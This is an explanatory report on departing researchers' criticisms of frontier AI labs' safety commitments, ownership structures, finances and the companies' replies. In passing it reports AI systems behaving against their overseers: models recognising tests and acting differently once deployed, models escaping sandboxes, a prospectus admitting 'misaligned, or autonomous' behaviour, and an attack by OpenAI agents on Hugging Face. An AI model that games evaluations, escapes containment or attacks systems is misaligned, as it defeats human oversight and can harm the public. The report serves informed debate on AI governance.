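# Former employees' criticism of AI companies' safety commitments, and whether governance can restrain the profit motive

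## AI companies' safety promises and legal structures

Since 2024, several researchers have left OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) and said publicly that commercial and competitive pressure overrides safety work there. All three companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their executives answer that they can build the technology carefully and that commercial success helps pay for that care. Much of the disagreement is about what the companies promised, who could hold them to it, and how much money is now at stake.

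### Why the labs warn about their own product

A frontier lab doesn't write a model's instructions by hand, as programmers do for ordinary software, but trains a neural network on very large amounts of data and adjusts it until it behaves acceptably in tests. Nobody can yet inspect the finished network and reliably tell how it will act in a situation the testers did not try. People might misuse a capable model, for instance to design a weapon or break into computer systems. The model might also act against the wishes of the people running it, and a sufficiently capable one could be hard to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both dangers, along with economic disruption, on the day the company's shares began trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

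Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that the first of its 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and may do so again. The warning alone is weak evidence of what executives believe, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk to make it harder for investors to sue over a disclosed danger. But after a close reading, the blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions the risk to human survival only briefly, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

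### Why the labs need investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary to expand research and deployment, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The founders had discussed the need for investors by 2018. Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, agreed at the time that it probably needed a for-profit arm with major backers, according to evidence OpenAI's lawyers presented in the lawsuit, SFist reported.

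The sums have grown quickly since. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that OpenAI then raised about $6.6 billion in 2024, $41 billion in a round that closed at the end of 2025, and $122 billion in March 2026. OpenAI argued for its latest change of legal form by saying it would let the company "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission".

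Most of this money goes on computing, and the sums are larger than any charitable donor gives. Mint reported that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

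Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic held back a new model for further testing, it would have to keep paying for the computers while postponing income from that model. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress against rivals that don't take them.

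### Safety commitments and who can enforce them

A safety commitment is a public promise by a lab about how it will handle these dangers. The promises come in several kinds:

- **Resources.** The company promises people, money or computing power for safety work. The best-known case is OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team, which it set up in July 2023 to work on steering AI smarter than people.
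- **Testing before release.** The company promises to check a new model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, sometimes with outside testers, before customers can use it.
- **Conditions for stopping.** The company says in advance what finding would make it delay a release or halt training.
- **Transparency.** The company promises to publish its test results, its safety rules and changes to those rules, or to report serious incidents.

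Usually only the company can enforce its safety promises. A member of the public who thinks a lab has broken its word has no contract to sue on. The board can discipline the executives, but it can also approve a weaker promise. Outsiders can intervene only in particular circumstances. A consumer-protection agency may act against a deceptive public claim, shareholders may sue over a misleading statement in a prospectus, and a state attorney general has authority over a charity's assets. That last power gave officials a say in OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* describes an 18-month negotiation involving two state attorneys general. Recent laws also turn some transparency promises into legal duties.

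The commitment Amodei made when Anthropic went public shows how loose such promises can be. He said that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, take as long as it needed to be confident they were safe, and not bend to business or political pressure. He did not say how that confidence would be tested, or name anyone outside the company who could declare the promise broken. Meanwhile, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry did too. Both statements can be true, because holding back one unsafe model is a smaller commitment than slowing down for years while competitors continue. But an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two Amodei had promised.

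Labs try to be more exact in a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a simplified example, a company sets a threshold that a model crosses if it could give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Before release, specialists test how much the model improves such a person's chances compared with a search engine and textbooks. If the model crosses the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule that out, the company may release it only with filters that block dangerous answers and strong protection against theft of the model.

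A safety policy that sets a threshold is more precise than a general promise to be careful, but the same company usually chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, judges the result and can amend the policy.

### Who owns and controls the labs

If safety promises depend on the company, it matters who controls the company. Founders and lawyers have tried several arrangements meant to keep investors from making the final decisions.

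Under **nonprofit control**, a charity's board appoints and can remove the directors of a profit-making company. OpenAI has used this arrangement since 2019, and its charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

A **capped-profit company** limits what investors can earn and owes anything above the limit to a nonprofit. OpenAI adopted this structure in 2019 and dropped it in October 2025, so its investors' returns are no longer capped.

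A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider interests besides shareholders' financial ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, says its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

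Here, a **trust** is a group of trustees who hold special voting shares but have no financial stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

| Lab | Legal form | Main owners | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit; unlisted | Microsoft 27% and OpenAI Foundation 26% in October 2025, before the share sales of 2026; other investors and staff | OpenAI Foundation |
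| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; on the stock market since November 2026 | Outside shareholders, including Google and Amazon; the seven founders own about 10% | Long-Term Benefit Trust for the majority; shareholders for the rest, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' hands |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a conventional listed company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes |
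| Meta | Conventional listed company | Meta's shareholders | Meta's shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, on the stock market since June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders | SpaceX's shareholders; founder Elon Musk holds high-vote shares |

The Foundation has more formal power than its 26 percent stake suggests, because its control does not depend on the size of that stake. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The charity that can overrule the business therefore also grows richer when the business does well.

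At Anthropic, the founders' 10 percent stake, reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), is also a poor measure of their control. They jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. thezvi adds that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compared this with the high-vote shares through which Zuckerberg controls Meta and Musk controls SpaceX. Such shares protect a founder from impatient investors but do not restrain a founder who is impatient himself, and neither Meta nor SpaceX has a trust or charity with authority over its founder.

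### Revenue, valuation and listing plans

Of the two companies that sell little besides AI, Anthropic is much better documented because it had to disclose its finances to list its shares. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion. US rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts for full years but not for part-years, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into shares, and the notes gained value as the company did. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting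 losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may yet have to issue. The stock fell below the offer price at one point but was 45 percent above it in early December.

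OpenAI's financial figures are unaudited and come from what it tells investors and from people who speak to reporters. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion before $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI more often quotes annualised revenue, which combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Hindustan Times reported that this figure was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI expects its actual revenue for 2026 to be lower, at $35 billion.

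That forecast appears in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report on 1 December. OpenAI was then still trying to complete a funding round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and now aims to list in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise this money while its sales run behind plan.

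### Departures and disputes, 2020 to 2026

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* is the source for most of the entries up to May 2024.

- **December 2020 to 2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman, who returns after 95 percent of staff demand that the board resign.
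- **Early 2024:** Elon Musk sues OpenAI over its turn to profit.
- **February to April 2024:** William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo leave OpenAI, which reportedly fires Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who lead the Superalignment team, resign, and OpenAI closes the team.
- **July 2024:** Whistleblowers complain to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements.
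- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, leaves.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes its conversion into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigns with a public letter.
- **18 May 2026:** A jury finds that Musk sued too late, and the judge dismisses his claims; his lawyer announces an appeal.
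- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic becomes the first frontier lab to list its own shares.

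## What former employees allege

The researchers who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in protest make different kinds of complaint. Some report what happened to their own teams, such as a shortage of computing power, while others mostly predict what will happen if the companies carry on as they are. Former employees are good witnesses to how a lab allocated its computing power, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone has to be judged on its reasoning, which outsiders can also check.

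The table lists the best-known critics in the order they left. Several worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

| Person | Job | Left | What the job let them see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Safety staffing and the handling of research papers |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team, OpenAI | May 2024 | The resources his team asked for and received |
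| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Company policy and preparations over six years |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | November 2024 | Product safety rules and tests for dangerous abilities |
| Tom Cunningham | Economics researcher, OpenAI | 2025 | Which economic findings the company wanted to publish |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | February 2026 | How the company designed and priced its models |
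| Mrinank Sharma | Head of the Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic | February 2026 | Defences against misuse and internal accountability |
| Alex Turner | Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | How managers answered staff objections |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Head of a research infrastructure team, Anthropic | About August 2026 | How colleagues weighed safety against staying ahead |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher on model training, OpenAI and then Anthropic | September 2026 | The making of new models at both labs |
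| David Robinson | Safety Transparency Lead, OpenAI | October 2026 | Safety work in the run-up to launches |

### Products crowd out safety work

Jan Leike made the most concrete complaint. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but after he resigned, he wrote in posts quoted by Lawfare that the team had spent recent months "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Like product teams, they need computing power to train a model, change something about the training and see whether its behaviour improves, so a shortage delays their experiments.

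Leike also made the broader charge that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring.

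Leike was well placed to know that his team was short of computing power. The reason for the shortage is harder to establish, because almost every team at a growing AI company wants more chips than it gets, and Leike did not publish the requests that managers turned down. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's words support the narrower and perhaps more plausible claim that managers can take a danger seriously and still give the next product priority for chips.

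Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16, Fortune (2024) reported, and he said the company was increasingly marginalising those who focused on it. He also objected to the influence of OpenAI's lobbyists over what researchers could publish. OpenAI could confirm or correct the headcount, but the number alone would not show whether researchers had quit in protest or managers had cut jobs.

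Kokotajlo said it felt as if Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been consolidating power since the board crisis of November 2023, but added that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He later joined other current and former employees in asking the labs to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.

Miles Brundage left on friendlier terms. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he worried when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 but later accepted it, partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern. He was also among the first to sign the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return. By October 2024 he had concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, he wrote that without "a concerted effort" AI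 would probably turn out less safe and less useful than it could be, and that he could be more effective outside the company.

That judgement is about readiness and is milder than Leike's. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left, and his colleague Rosie Campbell cited both events as reasons for her own resignation. A company can move a team's work elsewhere without abandoning it, but a reorganisation like this makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the work.

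In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults, saying it had dealt with the mental-health problems that had made it cautious. Steven Adler, who had once led product safety at OpenAI and had left a year earlier, responded in The New York Times that the company should publish evidence that it had solved those problems. He knew from experience how such content had caused trouble, but not whether the new safeguards worked, so he wanted to see the data.

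### A culture that learns by trial and error

David Robinson's criticism goes beyond how OpenAI divides its budget. He explained his resignation in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. These public reports, which OpenAI calls system cards, describe the tests it ran on a model and the safeguards it added.

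He objected most to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He said in WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person usually reads it before anything happens, and the company can fix the fault. An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer by itself, so it may do damage before anyone notices, and a company can learn from its failures only if they are small enough to recover from.

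Robinson wants the labs to work more like a commercial airport or a nuclear power station. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other checks catch the mistake. He argued that the labs have far less of this redundancy, even though an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, which quoted the comparison, adds that nuclear engineers and airlines also began with trial and error and learned their procedures from disasters, some of them more than half a century ago. Robinson argues that AI companies could borrow those lessons without repeating the disasters.

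A harder problem with the comparison is that redundancy works best when failures are unrelated. The mechanic's bad night does not make the co-pilot careless, but an AI agent that is good at getting through one barrier may get through the next in the same way. Robinson recognised this difficulty. Developers confine a model to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while also training it in skills that could help it break out. If the model becomes better at escaping than people are at containing it, he said, they will have to rely on having trained it to behave well when nobody is watching.

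Ordinary tests may not show whether they have succeeded. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes a scenario from Robinson's essay in which a model that recognises a test could aim for a good score and then behave quite differently in real use. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the two changes he therefore asked for. He said the companies should draw on safety experts from other fields, and that before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure those systems will make safe choices when unobserved. If that science is slow to arrive, the second request amounts to a pause.

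Robinson blamed temperament more than money. In his account, people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start out with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A company with no investors could make that mistake too, but it would probably be harder to correct at one that needs a new model every few months. Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Tom's Hardware reported that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found that next to impossible at the speed the company moved.

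His account of the pace is first-hand, and he had 12 launches to compare. He also cites public incidents that outsiders can judge as well as he can, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His warnings about loss of control are forecasts. He told WBOI that the outcomes he fears most are probably still some way off, but that he worries about attacks on power and water systems in the near term.

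### Advertising and unwelcome research

While Leike and Robinson were mainly worried about future systems, Zoë Hitzig was worried about how OpenAI would make money from the chatbot people already use. According to *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026), she announced her resignation in a guest essay for The New York Times the same week that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they assume it isn't trying to sell them anything. Hitzig argued that advertising based on those disclosures could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's published rules but worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising earns more when users talk for longer and when it uses what it knows about them. She compared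 OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and then gradually weakened that promise.

Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) overstated her position when it summed it up as a belief that the advertising strategy is incompatible with safe AI. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that adverts can help pay for it, and she offered alternatives: businesses could subsidise free users, an independent body could have binding oversight of personal data, or a trust with a legal duty to users could control the data. She reported a real change of business model from the inside, but the damage she described had not happened yet. Her argument depends on incentives, and she used Facebook's history as evidence that such incentives can wear down a company's rules.

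Before Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues an internal message accusing the company of turning his economics team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's negative effects, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. The public knows of the message through reporters, not from Cunningham, so it is weaker evidence than a signed statement. Managers also have innocent reasons to hold back a paper, such as weak results or confidential data.

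Still, Kokotajlo had described pressure on publication at the same company at least a year earlier, in a different field. If he and Cunningham are both right, outsiders would struggle to detect the problem because they wouldn't know the unpublished studies existed. Cunningham's complaint implies that a lab's researchers should be free to publish results the company dislikes.

### The race between labs

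Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can design its own successors. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to check each step.

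He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He said that people at Anthropic did understand, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him calling this reasoning "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace chat service).

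Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Coxon conceded to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, though he had worked there for only four months. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models. So his charge of irresponsibility concerns the decision to join the race, and his claim that safety work will suffer is a prediction.

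He said he had himself heard executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press, and that models recognising when someone was testing them had become a routine part of the work. Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported his account of the fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that concern increased with seniority. He said companies build AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

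Marks and Hubinger make it hard to dismiss the talk of extinction as marketing by a few malcontents. But they confirm only what people at Anthropic sincerely believe, and those people could still be wrong. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was about losing control of AI. The survey did not ask about the same ten-year period as Hubinger's estimate, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that his estimate does not depend on inside knowledge.

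The reasoning about rivals is more useful than the percentages. Suppose two labs both think the safest course is for both to slow down. If only one does, it loses customers and influence while the other builds the dangerous system anyway. Each may then decide to keep going, even though both would prefer an agreement. Steven Adler described this problem in January 2025, writing that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces pressure from others that may cut corners to catch up. If Adler and Coxon are right, replacing greedy executives with careful ones would not be enough.

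As a remedy, Coxon asked US labs to agree on a pace of development, and said the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more achievable. He said a global race would be harder to prevent and might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He also urged researchers not to keep their heads down on the grounds that the work is happening anyway. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

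### Stated values under pressure

Anthropic had mostly avoided public rebukes from its own staff before 2026, so Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter that February was news, although it was much gentler than Coxon's. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, posted on his blog, he thanked his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. He had researched why chatbots flatter their users and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. But he wrote that throughout his time there he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

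The letter gives no example. Sharma says in a footnote that he wrote about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements stop him from sharing. One of them, he says, is about strengthening the safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". That is fair, but it is hard to blame Sharma when he says he would like to publish the details and can't. For now, readers have only a senior employee's word that the pressure existed, and they can't tell which decisions it changed.

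News reports filled this gap with evidence about how Anthropic's model behaves, whereas Sharma's claim was about people who know their values and fail to act on them. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Anthropic's latest safety report had found its new model more susceptible to harmful misuse, including support for chemical weapons work, only weeks after the company had updated a "constitution" for Claude that bans such help. That finding is worrying, but it may only show that the training is imperfect. Sharma made no specific demands of Anthropic when he left, though the title of his internal document suggests that he wanted managers to be more open and accountable to staff.

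Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's contract with the Pentagon, after working on alignment there for more than two years. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he said the deal had no binding limits on the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leadership a 25-page alternative.

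Google says that it still opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments are not binding. These statements are compatible, because a company can sincerely oppose a use and still sign a contract that would not let it prevent that use. The dispute depends on the contract's wording, so anyone who can read the contract can settle it more easily than most of the others.

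Turner's wider remedy resembles Coxon's. He told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own, but asked how long it would be before another company, such as Meta or China's DeepSeek, refused to do the same. He wants coordination within the United States first, then with China. He also relayed a forecast from some experts inside the labs that AGI could arrive within nine months.

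### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Three months after leaving, he tried to explain in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) how a lab full of people who care about safety could end up weakening it. His argument does not depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest.

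He accepts Anthropic's founding idea that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks deeply and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. But someone who believes Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead of them, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier.

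If a safety team asked for three more months to test a model, managers at an ordinary company would weigh the delay against lost sales. Managers at a lab who reason as Zarkesh describes would also consider the danger of letting a less careful rival lead for three months. Caution then becomes a reason to hurry as well as to delay, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the stronger the reason to hurry may seem. Zarkesh says he was disturbed by how much it took for Anthropic to make a decision that risked falling behind.

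Zarkesh cites Anthropic's changes of strategy as evidence. At first, the company was unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He says Anthropic also weakened its safety policies. It removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with Claude. He does not explain why the data retention reversal matters, but misuse is presumably harder to investigate without records.

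The most original part of the argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it can't trust others to lead, so the better their intentions look, the weaker its excuse for speeding up becomes. The incentive is also personal, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may have made the world worse. Zarkesh says he noticed the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left, because intelligent and well-meaning colleagues shared his biases.

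He blames Anthropic for speeding up the AI race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers through distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He also says the company reduced cooperation because its views of competitors and of China, which he calls dogmatic and hawkish, made agreements harder to reach.

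Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its precedents for safety and transparency. He singles out recent sacrifices that Anthropic made without waiting for others: it brought in embedded evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These examples count against any strong version of his theory, because Anthropic did accept the risk of falling behind. They are compatible with a weaker version in which it accepts that risk rarely and late.

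A reason for bias doesn't prove that Anthropic's judgement of OpenAI is wrong, since a convenient belief can still be true. If Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, its lead may be worth some compromises. Zarkesh gives better grounds for doubting that Anthropic's leaders can settle the matter by themselves. He could observe his colleagues' attitudes first-hand, but his claims about the race are harder to weigh because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved without Anthropic.

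He proposes that the labs agree on a pace, relying on trust between them. He welcomed OpenAI's decision in November to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Lower losses generally mean a more capable model, so rivals could in principle use the figure to set a shared pace. He called the disclosure an olive branch because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would follow. He admitted that the measure is only a rough guide to the harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest.

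Zarkesh thinks outside evaluators would not remove the need for trust, since any agreement will leave ambiguities and judgement calls. He wants Amodei and Altman to speak directly (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). Anthropic has long hoped to influence other labs by setting a good example, but he argues that this works poorly without trust and cooperation between labs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*).

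### The shared argument

Most of these complaints fit into a single argument, though no one critic has put it in quite this form:

1. Frontier labs are trying to build systems that could do enormous harm, and nobody has a reliable way to make such systems behave as intended.
2. Finding a way takes staff, computing power and time that the same company could spend on products or on a more capable model.
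3. A lab that makes this sacrifice alone risks losing customers, investors or its lead to a rival that does not.
4. When safety and speed conflict, the people in charge therefore tend to choose speed, even if they care about safety.
5. The same people can weaken or reinterpret the company's safety commitments.
6. So the public cannot rely on a lab's own promises, and something outside the individual lab has to change.

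The argument's fourth premise relies most on insiders' accounts, and the insiders disagree about it. Leike and Kokotajlo described such choices at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Zarkesh saw a strong reluctance to fall behind, while Coxon, who worked there for a much shorter time, had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. Hitzig's criticism doesn't need the first premise, because advertising could exploit a chatbot's users even if the chatbot posed no danger to humanity.

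The former employees also differ about why labs choose speed. Leike and Hitzig blamed products and revenue, Robinson blamed overconfidence, and Coxon and Zarkesh blamed the fear that somebody worse will win. A limit on investors' returns might ease the pressure for revenue, but it would do little about overconfidence, and a charity could race as hard as a company if it feared its rivals.

Leike was still asking OpenAI's leaders to reorder their priorities, so he had not given up on the company reforming itself. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Robinson as writing that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", although he told WBOI that government could make redundancy an expectation. Coxon would consider a temporary ban, and Turner wants the US and China to coordinate.

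Turner and Zarkesh disagree most about OpenAI. Turner told NDTV that the company had been "very bad for the world overall". Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI is one obstacle to an agreement to slow down.

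## How the companies answer

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic agree with many of their departing employees that AI could be extremely dangerous, but disagree with them about what a responsible company should do. The leaders' replies to individual resignations have been brief, so the best version of their case comes largely from documents they wrote on other occasions.

OpenAI gave one of its fuller direct replies after Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. Greg Brockman, writing for himself and Sam Altman in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, said that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before the idea was popular and had helped develop tests for catastrophic risk. They said future systems would need much more safety work. They did not know when those systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar, but wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".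 In his own post, Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do".

Both men accepted Leike's general criticism, but neither addressed the one that was easiest to check, that his team had gone short of computing power. They also didn't mention that OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its total computing power. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) complained that they gave few specifics about how the company prioritises safety.

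### Safety research on the most capable models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and then built a competitor to it, which looks like an odd choice for people who feared a race. They explained it in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Safety researchers need to experiment on frontier models, they argued, so the world needs an institution that can work with large models and also put safety first. Small models would be cheaper to study, but Anthropic gave four reasons why they are not enough:

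- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. A model too weak to deceive its testers, for example, can't teach them how to catch one that does.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to learn how a method's results change as models grow, because they will have to rely on it in models that don't exist yet.
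- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could supply it.

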